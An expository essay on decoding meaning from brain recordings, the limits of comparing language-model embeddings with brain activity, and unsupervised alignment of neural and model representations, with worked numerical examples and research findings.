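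Another way is to remove the prior's advantage. Researchers can have the decoder pick which of a hundred equally natural sentences describes what the person saw, so that fluency cannot help it choose. They can also give the decoder brain activity from a different part of the story. If the output still matches the original part just as well, the match did not come from the brain. The most demanding test would use phrases like "left at the church", where the language model predicts something else, because the prior pushes the decoder towards the wrong answer.

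These controls matter more with weaker signals. *Brain-CLIPLM*, a system for EEG, first recovers a few cues to the meaning of a sentence and then has a language model rebuild the sentence from them. Its design is based on the argument that noisy EEG is better suited to identifying a few cues than to specifying every word and its grammar. That seems sensible, but it means the language model supplies the grammar and most of the wording.

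Decoding single words leaves less room for a decoder to add content of its own. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) pooled EEG and MEG recordings from 723 people who read or heard five million words in three languages. The system could decode some words that were not in its training data. It worked better with MEG than with EEG, and better for reading than for listening. Its performance kept improving with more data, so these instruments can probably recover more than current scores show.

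### Who did what to whom

A list such as "bird, snake, eat" conveys much less than a sentence because it doesn't show which animal ate the other. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) tried to recover relations of this kind from fMRI scans of six people watching short videos.

He first used a language model to turn written captions of the videos into features, then fitted linear models to predict those features from activity across the whole brain. Given activity from a new video, the linear models produce a list of features but no words. A second language model then searches for a sentence with matching features, starting from a meaningless placeholder. In each round, the system masks or inserts words, the second model fills the gaps in many ways, and the system keeps the candidates whose features best match the decoded ones. After 100 rounds, the result is usually a coherent description.

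When Horikawa compared each description decoded from brain activity with the captions of 100 videos, the right video's captions were the closest match about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. This is stronger evidence that the decoder recovered meaning than a well-written description alone, though each test used activity averaged over five viewings.

Horikawa then tested whether the second language model had imposed the order of the words. Shuffling the words of a description made it a worse match for the features decoded from the brain. Even when he shuffled only the nouns, the original order ranked in the top 0.001% of the variants. When he trained the linear models on captions with scrambled words, the same search produced incoherent strings, though many of the words still suited the video. So the second language model cannot have created the coherence by itself.

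The relationships described in a decoded sentence could still come from the captions used in training. A scan might reveal a man and a horse but nothing about what they are doing. If men usually ride horses in the training captions, the linear models will tend to predict the features of "a man rides a horse", and the search will find that sentence. Shuffling its words would make the match worse here too, even though only the man and the horse came from the brain. A better test would use pairs of videos that show the same two animals in opposite roles, because the usual arrangement would be wrong for one video in each pair.

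*Neuro-Symbolic Decoding of Neural Activity* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes NEURONA, a system that decodes relations by answering questions. It takes an fMRI recording and a question about the picture the participant saw, such as whether it contains a person holding a baseball bat. It splits the question into concepts and learns how activity in different brain regions relates to each concept. The system did better when it used its evidence about the person and the bat to judge the "holding".

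This result may mean that the brain's representation of an action depends on who is acting and on what. A simpler explanation is that the answers can often be guessed without a scan. Some of NEURONA's questions ask how a named person and object are related, and people in photographs of baseball bats, for example, are usually holding them. As with Tang's decoder, the useful measure is how much better NEURONA does than a model that has no scan. Wang and colleagues make a related point about earlier systems, which researchers usually scored by how many words their answers shared with the correct text. An answer can have most of the correct words and still get the relation wrong.

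### Reconstructing pictures

Image decoders have the same two ingredients, with an image generator in place of the language model. The generator is usually a diffusion model, which has learned from huge numbers of photographs to turn random noise into a realistic picture step by step. Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-IT*, warn that these generators can produce realistic images even with little guidance from the brain. Many earlier reconstructions looked attractive but showed the wrong thing, or showed the right thing in the wrong place and colour.

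Their own system, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed thousands of photographs in a powerful MRI scanner. The system sorts about 40,000 voxels, mostly in visual areas, into 128 groups with similar roles. One branch uses the activity of these groups to predict the picture's layout and produce a blurry sketch, and the other uses it to predict features of the picture's content. The diffusion model starts from a noisy version of the sketch and refines it, guided by the content features.

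Beliy and colleagues also tested the branches separately. One score measures how often a reconstruction's content matches the picture the person saw better than it matches another picture, so guessing would give 50%. The sketch alone scored 86% and the complete system 96%. On a measure of visual structure, where 1 is a perfect match, the sketch scored 0.505 and the final picture 0.486. The final picture is therefore easier to recognise than the sketch, but slightly less faithful to the structure of what the person saw.

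A score of 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because the alternative picture may be completely different, such as a kitchen instead of a giraffe. At this score, an average of three or four wrong pictures in a set of 100 would match the reconstruction better than the right one does.

The last step passes the image through a standard generator to make it look better. In Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity and turns them into pictures*, Beliy calls this "beautification" and acknowledges that it can add details that don't come from the brain data. A sharp eye or a well-drawn leaf in the final image may therefore reflect only how eyes and leaves usually look.

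### Moving a decoder to a new brain

Sixteen hours in a scanner is too much to ask of most people, and the Natural Scenes Dataset took up to 40 hours per person. Using data from other people's brains can greatly reduce the scanning time each person needs, provided researchers can align the brains.

Researchers usually adapt a decoder to a new person by using shared stimuli. The new participant listens to the same stories as an earlier participant, or watches the same films. Because both brains responded to the same moments of the story or film, a program can learn to convert the new person's brain activity into the pattern the earlier person would have produced. The converted activity then goes into a decoder trained on many hours of the earlier person's data. With up to about an hour of scanning from the new person, language decoders built this way have outperformed decoders trained on that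 person's data alone. Films work as well as stories for learning the conversion, which suggests that much of what these decoders use is not tied to spoken words.

Brain-IT's participants can each see different pictures, as long as the researchers know which ones. All participants share one network, and the only part specific to a person is a list of 512 numbers for each voxel, describing what that voxel contributes. For a new person, Beliy and colleagues leave the shared network unchanged and fit only these lists. They also add training examples made from ordinary photographs, using an encoding model to predict how the person's brain would have responded to each.

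With one hour of scans from a new person, Brain-IT scored 93% on the content measure. MindEye2, an earlier system, scored 79% with one hour and needed the full 40 hours to reach 93%. Beliy and colleagues report recognisable reconstructions from as little as 15 minutes of data. Brain-IT still depends on long scans, because its shared network learned from other people who each spent 40 hours in the scanner.

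Some decoders now need no training data from a new person. Guo, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference*, trained a system on one group of people and tested it on others. It was more accurate on average than three rival systems on all four datasets. But the task was to choose among two to five options, such as which movement a person was imagining or which emotion she felt, which is much simpler than decoding a stranger's story.

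Guo and colleagues also address representational drift. In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, made over 208 days while people produced spoken commands, the average similarity between sessions was 0.39 in the raw signals and 0.80 in the representation their system computed from them. They conclude that the brain may keep its thoughts stable by inference, without fixed patterns of activity. But the data show only that the system's representation was more stable than the raw signals, because a decoder that learns to ignore differences between sessions will have a stable representation whether or not the brain does anything similar.

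Each of these methods still starts from known content in at least one person's brain. A separate question is whether researchers could align two brains without any shared or known stimuli. The answer bears on whether brain activity alone determines what that activity means.

### Perceived, imagined and stored content

Most results so far concern things people were seeing or hearing at the time. Perception is the easiest case, because the stimulus drives the brain strongly and researchers know exactly what it was and when it occurred.

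Imagined content is harder to decode, but decoders can recover some of it. Tang and colleagues asked three people to silently tell themselves five one-minute stories. For each person, the decoded text was similar enough to each story to identify it among the five. Horikawa's method, trained only on brain activity recorded while people watched videos, also produced descriptions of videos they were recalling. His Japanese participants were not native English speakers, but the descriptions were in English, the language of his models. The method also worked without activity from the brain's language network. The decoder therefore supplied the words to describe visual content rather than transcribing an inner voice.

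Brain-IT still cannot reconstruct what people imagine. "We're not reading people's thoughts," Michal Irani, one of its creators, told Live Science. She explained that the system relies on the way a seen image passes from the eyes through successive visual areas. Memories and imagined scenes reactivate those areas only weakly and in part, and there is no exact picture of them to train on or to check the result against. Guo and colleagues do report reconstructing imagined images, with the main objects and scenes preserved in their examples. They report that their reconstructions resemble the target more than those of one other method do, but this does not establish how often someone could recognise the imagined picture.

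These decoders work on brain activity, so they can recover content only while a person is perceiving it or bringing it to mind. The woman who knows the way to the bakery still knows it while she is asleep or busy with her taxes, but none of these decoders could find the route then. Horikawa's participants recalled videos on request, so his method decoded their act of remembering, not the stored trace that made it possible. For the same reason, no decoder described here can list what a person knows; at best it could recover, one at a time, the things that person agrees to think about.

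### Whether the brain uses what a decoder finds

Even if a decoder passes all these controls and the information it recovers really was in the recording, the brain may never use that information.

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the idea that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They reply that decoding only requires patterns that differ reliably between conditions, so it can succeed even if the brain doesn't use the information. Similarly, an outsider could work out when a family cooks dinner from their electricity meter, even though the family doesn't use the meter to decide when to eat.

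Many neuroscientists defend the dictum by restricting it to linear decoders, which only add up weighted inputs. A neuron can do roughly the same, so whatever a linear decoder extracts should be available to other neurons. Ritchie and colleagues object that this shows only that the brain could use the information. Even that is doubtful with fMRI, because Horikawa's linear models add up voxels from the whole brain, while a neuron receives signals from particular cells and has no access to blood oxygen levels in distant regions.

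Tang and colleagues decoded a story separately from several regions of the cortex. If each region yields similar text, decoding alone cannot show which ones a listener relies on to follow the plot. The listener might use all of them, or some might only reflect processing done elsewhere.

Behaviour can help show whether the brain uses a pattern to perform a task. If it does, the person should do worse when the pattern is weak or misleading. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) tested this with people sorting briefly shown objects into categories. A decoder could distinguish the categories using patterns from either early visual areas or a later area that responds to object shape, but only in the later area were the patterns clearer on trials where people answered correctly. In the monkey recordings of Rigotti and colleagues, much of the cells' diversity disappeared on error trials, which also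 supports a role for that diversity in performing the task.

Ritchie and colleagues favour connecting decoding to behaviour in this way. Doing so considerably strengthens the evidence that the brain uses the decoded pattern, but cannot prove it, because something else might cause both the clear pattern and the correct answer. Alertness, for example, may help a person answer correctly and also make activity clearer throughout her brain, including in areas that contribute nothing to her choice.

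Stimulation addresses this objection by changing the activity directly. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving, and used a weak current to stimulate small clusters of neurons that responded most strongly to one direction. The monkeys then reported that direction more often. This is strong evidence that the monkeys use those neurons to judge motion, not just that the neurons carry information about it.

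The experiment worked because neighbouring neurons in that part of the brain prefer similar directions of motion, so a single electrode can stimulate a group of neurons with similar preferences. As far as anyone knows, meaning isn't laid out this way at that scale. *Neurorights in History* notes that researchers can predict that stimulating the temporal lobe will make a person see or hear things that aren't there, but not what those things will be. To test Tang's decoder as Salzman tested motion, researchers would have to replace a listener's pattern for "cigarette" with her pattern for "beer", then ask her what the stranger in the story had wanted. No stimulation method available in people is precise enough to do that.

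## What language models that predict brain activity do and do not explain

Tang's story decoder works because a language model's embeddings can predict brain activity. Many researchers have gone further and suggested that the model and the brain may process language in similar ways, so scientists could study the model to learn about the brain. They usually report how well a model predicts brain activity as a single number, the brain score.

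### How researchers calculate a brain score

Suppose several people listen to stories in an MRI scanner. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Researchers give the same text to a language model and record the activity in one of its layers at each word. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, this gives an embedding of 1,600 numbers.
2. They line the embeddings up with the scans. One scan covers several words, so they add the embeddings together, average them or keep only the last one. They also allow a few seconds for blood flow to respond.
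3. They fit an encoding model to each voxel or electrode, as Huth and colleagues did for their map of word meanings. It is a linear regression, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers.
4. They correlate its predictions with the real recording, using data left out of the fitting.
5. They often divide the result by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that even a perfect model could reach with such noisy data.

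If the correlation is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.5, the score is 0.4.

Plain regression with 1,600 weights and a few hundred scans will fit a lot of noise. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which discourages large weights. It chooses the weights β that minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

Here y is the voxel's activity and X is a table with one row of embedding numbers for each scan. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by λ, which sets the penalty for large weights. Setting λ to zero gives plain regression.

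This procedure gives each voxel its own weights and requires only that the weighted sum of the embedding's values follow that voxel's activity, so the embedding itself does not have to look like brain activity.

### The results that started the field

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, which was trained to predict the next word of a text, did best. In one dataset it accounted for all the variation that was not due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better, and Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. A year later, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues argued in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*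 (2022) that people and these models share some of the principles by which they process language.

Schrimpf found that models with random weights, which had not been trained on any text, predicted brain activity surprisingly well. One explanation was that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, makes computations more brain-like even before training.

### What simpler features can predict

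In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) looked for simpler explanations in the same three datasets. They focused on a two-part fMRI experiment in which people read short passages one sentence at a time.

Schrimpf's analysis assigned sentences to the training and test data at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as several training sentences. This is a problem because brain activity changes slowly, so two measurements made close together resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the text. To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no language in it. It treats two sentences as similar if they come from the same passage and as unrelated otherwise.

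With the random split, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one part of the experiment and 63% in the other. When the team held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers going from looking worst to looking best.

Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for at least 98% of the variance in brain activity that the untrained model explained. Random weights preserve both features. A step inside the network gives every word's embedding a small positive average, so the embeddings of a longer sentence add up to a larger total. The network also adds a fixed pattern for each position in the text, which makes the representations of sentences at the same position similar.

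Feghhi and colleagues then analyzed the trained model's predictions by adding features one kind at a time. The table gives the share of the variance in brain activity that GPT-2 XL explained that each set of features could also explain, with whole passages held out.

| Features | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also word embeddings that ignore context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
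| Also embeddings for each sense of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The second row only partly supports critics of brain scores, because word embeddings that ignore context still carry meaning. Adding these embeddings roughly doubled the share in the first part. The result does weaken the claim that the score reflects a language model's sophisticated use of context. GPT-2 XL on its own also explained only 3% to 4% of the raw variance in these voxels, so there was little explained variance to divide up.

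Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to 44 models. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, they no longer found a significant correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores among the models that use context. Schrimpf had also reported that models that use only the preceding words, like GPT-2, beat models that use the words on both sides. Hadidi's team found that this result depended heavily on how they extracted the embeddings. The models that use only preceding words did significantly better in 51% of comparisons when the team kept only the last embedding from each sentence of the passages, but in fewer than 10% when it averaged or summed the embeddings.

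In the passage dataset, text position, word rate and context-free embeddings together accounted for over 85% of the variance in brain activity that GPT-2 XL explained. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% of the variance the model explained in recordings of people reading single sentences, and nearly all of it in the story dataset.

This may not all be an artefact. While people read a sentence, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, apparently because the reader is building up its meaning. A feature that counts words will predict that rise. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the brain is responding to position itself or to language that varies with position.

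### What defenders of the method reply

On his page *Open reviews* (2025), Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works with these models, reviewed a 2025 preprint of Hadidi's paper. He accepts that the random splits were a mistake and undermine Schrimpf's central results. He worries that people will use the correction to dismiss the whole research programme.

Nastase checked other studies and found that most had split their data properly, including Goldstein's paper, which he co-authored. He also considers Schrimpf's datasets odd, because they are small and mostly use short, isolated texts that give a language model little context. In larger studies of people listening to stories, models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores. One of these studies used fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, and another had each participant listen to five hours of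 stories. Nastase adds that many fMRI studies since Huth's map of word meanings have controlled for word rate.

Hadidi and colleagues concede much of this in the published paper. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed on other datasets had used random splits, and they limit their conclusions to Schrimpf's three datasets. Feghhi and colleagues had already said that complex features might have a much larger advantage in datasets with many hours of recordings from each person.

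So the criticism refutes a particular set of claims, but not the correlation between language models and brains, which more recent work supports. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations remain when researchers compress the embeddings or measure similarity in other ways, and that they appear only with models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) finds that language models predict activity across a wide brain network in speakers of Mandarin, English and French.

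The explanation in terms of prediction has less support. If the brain score came from prediction, the layers with the highest scores should be the ones that best reflect how surprising each word is, but the cross-lingual study found no such pattern. It concluded that the match between models and brains is more robust than it had seemed, but weaker evidence that they share mechanisms. A correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores could also have another cause. To predict text well, a model has to pick up many kinds of information about words, and some of that will be useful for predicting the activity of a brain that works quite differently.

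Language models also predict some brain responses badly. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used a language model to look for patterns in these responses, and two areas stood out, social and emotional understanding and everyday physical knowledge. Extra training on those subjects improved GPT-2 XL's predictions, though all the recordings came from people following stories.

### Why even a sound score leaves the code open

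If researchers split the data properly and control for every confound, a high score shows that the embeddings contain information that varies with the voxel's activity. Mathematically, though, the score is not enough to identify which features the brain uses to represent that information.

Take a voxel that responds to words for food. One model describes each word by two features, whether it names a food and whether it names an animal. Regression gives "food" a weight of 5 and "animal" a weight of 0. Another model describes the same words with two other features:

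U = 0.8 × food + 0.6 × animal

V = 0.8 × animal − 0.6 × food

Regression now gives U a weight of 4 and V a weight of −3. Because 4U − 3V equals 5 × food, the two models make the same predictions.

| Word | Food | Animal | U | V | 5 × food | 4U − 3V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

The two models' predictions also agree for every other word, including words left out of the fitting, so their brain scores are equal. A scientist with the food-and-animal model would say that the voxel represents food, while a scientist with the other model would say that it combines U and V, which have no names. Neither could use the score to prove the other wrong.

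The same holds for any number of features. If A is a matrix that has an inverse, a model with features XA can use the weights A⁻¹β, and

(XA)(A⁻¹β) = Xβ

Plain regression therefore fits equally well after any invertible linear change of the features, as long as there are enough data to determine the weights. Schrimpf's datasets were often too small for that. Nastase points out that with 1,600 features and as few as 243 sentences, plain regression has no single solution, and he asks how the original analysis arrived at one.

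Ridge regression is only slightly more selective. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 5² + 0² = 25 for food and animal, and 4² + (−3)² = 25 for U and V. The sums are equal because U and V are the original axes rotated by about 37 degrees, and rotation does not change this sum. Ridge regression therefore makes identical predictions after any rotation of the axes, whatever the penalty strength λ.

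Stretching a feature does affect ridge regression. If "food" ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the weight needed would fall from 5 to 0.5, and the penalty from 25 to 0.25. Ridge regression could then pick up the voxel's response to food from less data. So one model may beat another because something the voxel responds to has a larger range in that model, which doesn't show that the brain has a separate signal for it.

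Some researchers avoid regression and instead test whether items that are similar in the model are similar in the brain. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of this kind, is also unaffected by rotations of the representations.

### Tests in which the right answer is known

The food example is small and artificial, so it doesn't show how often the method goes wrong in practice. We can't check this on a brain, because nobody knows the correct model of one. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with artificial vision networks whose designs they knew.

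Researchers took six networks with different designs and treated each in turn as the "brain" to be predicted. They recorded 3,000 units in each layer of this target network while it processed images, then tried to predict the units' activity from each of six candidate networks. One candidate had the same design and training as the target, but usually a different random starting point. If brain scores identify designs, that candidate should score highest every time.

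The candidate with the right design scored highest for most layers. But for several layers in three of the six networks, a candidate with the wrong design had a higher typical score. In one case, the best match for ResNet18, in which signals travel only forwards, was CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. A neuroscientist who trusted the score would have concluded that ResNet18 has feedback. Researchers have argued for feedback in the monkey visual system partly because networks with feedback predict neurons better.

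These were ideal conditions, with no noise and the right answer always among the candidates, neither of which is true of a real brain. Han and colleagues also tried a more realistic question, whether a target is a convolutional network, which analyses images patch by patch, or a transformer. They used 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, none identical to the target. The two families' scores overlapped in almost every layer and did not differ significantly in many layers.

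On real recordings from monkeys, very different networks scored almost the same in most visual areas. AlexNet, an older vision network, predicted the monkey brain about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet trained from a different starting point. If even a correct model would score no higher than that, it would be hard to identify a better model by its score.

Han and colleagues also see reasons for optimism, because the methods do better than chance and improve with natural images and deeper layers. Recording every unit in the target also made the correct network stand out much more clearly on the similarity measure. Better instruments may therefore reduce some of the difficulty, but they will not reduce the rotation problem.

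In a related test on behaviour, *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which object in a set is the odd one out. They then used each model to generate artificial judgments and checked which model fitted those best. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the judgments.

Stricter comparisons can distinguish between models that look equal on an ordinary brain score. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests whether a model that matches one visual area also resembles the other areas as much as that area does. These patterns of similarity between areas are very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them.

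Researchers can also change a model and observe the effects, as The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* recommends. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* trained language models to predict brain activity badly while staying good at predicting text. These models did worse on a set of more than 200 language tasks than matched models whose brain predictions were intact. This suggests that how well a model predicts brain activity depends on something useful for language, but it doesn't identify what.

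### Replacing embeddings with features that have names

Even a perfect match between a language model and brain activity would explain one opaque system with another. An embedding mixes meaning, grammar and much else, and its individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name. *Back to the Feature* argues that a single score does not show which of those numbers produce the match. Several groups have therefore tried to predict brain activity from features that people can name.

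*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) takes its features from an older list of 65 properties, such as colour, taste, motion, harm and pleasantness. People had rated 535 isolated words on each property from 0 to 6. But "knife" suggests more harm in a sentence about a cut hand than in one about chopping vegetables, and no team of human raters could score every word of every story in context. *SCRIBE* instead uses four language models to rate the words in context, averages their ratings, and predicts brain activity from only the 65 averaged ratings.

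To check the ratings, Kolling and colleagues asked 921 people to rate 323 pairs of a word and a property, with and without a sentence designed to strengthen or weaken the link. The sentences shifted both people's and SCRIBE's ratings in the expected direction. The correlation between SCRIBE's ratings and the average human rating was 75% to 81% of the noise ceiling, but SCRIBE rated the properties about one point too low on average.

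They then used SCRIBE to predict fMRI responses in seven people listening to *The Moth Radio Hour*, training on nine stories and testing on a tenth. Ratings that took the previous ten words into account predicted activity better than ratings of isolated words. Over the whole brain, SCRIBE did about as well as QAEmb, an earlier system that describes each word by a language model's answers to 35 yes-or-no questions. SCRIBE did better than QAEmb in the angular gyrus, an area towards the back of the brain that many researchers associate with combining meanings. Embeddings from the language model LLaMA2-7B outperformed SCRIBE.

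Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, measured how much of LLaMA's success the named properties could account for. They fitted one regression with LLaMA's embeddings, one with SCRIBE's ratings and one with both. LLaMA alone explained 0.039 of the variance, SCRIBE alone explained 0.028, and the two together explained 0.039. The part they share is what remains after subtracting the joint figure from the sum of the separate ones:

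0.039 + 0.028 − 0.039 = 0.028

This is 71% of what LLaMA explained and almost everything SCRIBE explained. The other 29% of what LLaMA explained is still unidentified. Some of it may come from earlier parts of the story, because LLaMA had at least 256 preceding words to draw on and SCRIBE had ten. Giving both models the same context would show how much, but Kolling and Toneva haven't done this. These percentages are shares of a small total, because LLaMA explained only about 4% of the variance. The rest is a mixture of noise and brain activity that neither model captures.

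The 71% kept with only 65 features may overstate how much of the match is about meaning. SCRIBE scores words such as "the" and "of" as zero, and the regression uses each property's total for each scan. A scan that covers more content words therefore tends to have higher totals on every property, so the ratings also partly reflect word rate, the confound that predicted brain activity so well in Schrimpf's datasets. Kolling and Toneva found that the properties relate to one another in much the same way after word rate is removed, which suggests that the ratings do capture meaning. However, that check does not measure how well the ratings would predict brain activity with word rate removed.

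No single property accounted for much of the shared part. Removing the most important one, "number", reduced it by about 3%, because related properties could compensate. Removing the top 20 together reduced it by 27%. Concrete properties such as face, body and music shared more with LLaMA than abstract ones such as benefit and duration did.

The rotation problem also applies to named features. Anyone could rotate SCRIBE's 65 properties into 65 nameless mixtures and get the same brain score. The names let a scientist describe in ordinary words some of the information that brain activity carries, but they don't show that the brain sorts meaning by colour, harm or taste.

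The list is also much too coarse to capture most of what a person knows. It includes "landmark" and "path", so SCRIBE might help explain why some voxels respond when a woman hears directions to the bakery. But "left at the church" and "right at the church" would probably get nearly the same ratings, and so would directions that mention a church in any other town.

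## Whether brain activity alone fixes what it means

Researchers could train the decoders described so far because they knew what was in the stories and pictures. Suppose a stranger receives a recording of every spike in a woman's brain and nothing else. He doesn't know where she lives, what she was looking at or what has happened to her. Could he work out that one pattern of activity is about the church where she turns left for the bakery?

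Some philosophers think that a recording of a brain's activity could be enough, at least in principle, to work out what the activity means. In their view, a brain state gets its content from its relations to other states of the same brain. Others hold that content depends partly on the world outside the brain, or on the brain's past. If this second view is right, two identical recordings could have different meanings.

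### Meaning as a position among other meanings

The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland developed a version of the first view that suits neural data. If we treat the firing rates of a group of neurons as coordinates, each pattern of activity is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As a network learns to tell things apart, the points for similar things end up close together. According to Churchland's state-space semantics, a pattern gets its meaning from its position relative to the others. The pattern for wolves is about wolves because it lies near the pattern for dogs, a little further from the one for cats and far from the one for teapots.

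The American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked this idea in their book *Holism* (1992). No two people have the same neurons, so the axes of their spaces differ. To compare positions in the two spaces, we must know which axes mean the same thing, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. They also argued that if each thought got its meaning from all the others, what a person means by "dog" would depend on what she means by "lightbulb", and communication would be impossible.

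The axes don't matter if we compare only the distances between points, as Laakso and Cottrell argued in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and in a longer article in 2000. For each of two networks, they list the distances between every pair of patterns, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances for m stimuli, and then correlate the two lists. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly stretching either space doesn't change the correlation, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

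They trained 20 small artificial networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different sense organs, they gave the networks the samples in four numerical formats. Among networks with the same format, the distances always correlated above 0.87. The correlation was still above 0.8 across three of the formats, but it was lower for the fourth, which did little more than number the samples in order. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten internal units had an average correlation of 0.93 if they used the same format. The correlation between that experiment's two formats was only about 0.3, probably because the networks had less training.

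So researchers can test whether two spaces have similar relations, which Fodor and Lepore had denied. The experiment reveals less about where meaning comes from, because Laakso and Cottrell trained every network to give the same five answers, which pushed the spaces towards the same layout. They also had to know which sample had produced each point to pair up the distances.

Neuroscientists make the same kind of comparison between brains, which they call representational similarity analysis. Baker and colleagues note that the distances are enough to predict how well a linear decoder could divide the stimuli into any two groups. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that such comparisons can mislead researchers about the mechanisms behind the distances.

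### Matching two systems without labels

The stranger has no labels for the woman's patterns, but he could compare them with the patterns of a second person, whose labels he knows, and look for the matching that best preserves the distances between patterns. This method, called unsupervised alignment, differs from aligning two brains through shared stories or films, where researchers know which moments correspond.

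Suppose that in the labelled brain, the distance from dog to wolf is 2, from dog to cat 3 and from wolf to cat 4. The woman's brain has three unlabelled patterns, P, Q and R. The distance from P to Q is 3, from P to R 4 and from Q to R 2. The stranger can match the patterns to the labels in six ways. For each way, he subtracts each distance in one brain from the corresponding distance in the other, squares the three differences and adds up the squares.

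| Dog | Wolf | Cat | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | R | 6 |
| P | R | Q | 8 |
| Q | P | R | 2 |
| Q | R | P | 0 |
| R | P | Q | 6 |
| R | Q | P | 2 |

Only the fourth matching fits exactly, so Q is dog, R is wolf and P is cat. If all three distances were equal in both brains, all six matchings would fit exactly, and measuring the distances more accurately would not help him choose.

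Measurement error can also mislead him. If he measured the distance from Q to R as 2.6 instead of 2, and from P to Q as 2.4 instead of 3, the correct matching would have a mismatch of 0.72. The matching that swaps wolf and cat would have only 0.32, so he would choose the wrong one.

With ten concepts there are already 3,628,800 matchings, too many to check by hand. Researchers often use a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the matching Γ that minimises

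Σ |D_ij − D′_kl|² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Here D_ij is the distance between items i and j in the first system, and D′_kl is the distance between items k and l in the second. Γ_ik is the weight that matches item i to item k, and the sum runs over every choice of i, j, k and l. For a one-to-one matching, the sum equals the mismatch in the table times a constant. The method can also split an item's weight among several candidates.

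Unsupervised alignment works on real brains, at least for vision. Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, used large sets of recordings made while mice and people looked at natural scenes. They could align the same visual area across individuals within each species. They could also align different higher visual areas with each other, so a good alignment doesn't show that two areas do the same job.

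Even people and machines can be similar enough to align. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared how people and large language models judge the similarity of 93 colours, and found that the two structures correspond. But some structures match only roughly. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared people's visual judgements of materials with their verbal descriptions, and found that the two aligned by broad category but not item by item. With an alignment that rough, a stranger might learn that the woman was thinking of a building, but not which one.

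### Reading an unknown model's embeddings

The clearest figures come from artificial systems. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to read text embeddings from an unknown language model by using a different model that they could run. Their system, vec2vec, learns to translate embeddings from one model's space into the other's. They trained it on embeddings of two million short passages from questions and Wikipedia articles, with a separate set of one million passages for each model.

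During training, another network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec adjusts its translations to make them harder to distinguish. This alone would allow a translation that mapped dog embeddings to cat embeddings, as long as the overall mix of embeddings looked right. Jha and colleagues therefore also require that an embedding return to its starting point after translation into the other space and back, and that translation preserve the relations between pairs of embeddings. When they dropped either requirement, vec2vec stopped finding the right embedding.

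In a test of vec2vec on 20 pairings of five text models, the translated embedding was closer to the right one than to any of 8,191 others 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pairing. Gromov–Wasserstein matching almost never found the right embedding when the two models had different basic designs, even though it was given the candidates in advance.

The translations also preserved enough meaning to reveal information from private documents. Another program generated text from the translated embeddings of 50 company emails, and the language model GPT-4o classified that text as revealing something about the original for up to 80% of them. For an email headed "Enron Bashing on Frontline", the program produced a garbled line about public complaints from employees of "NROn".

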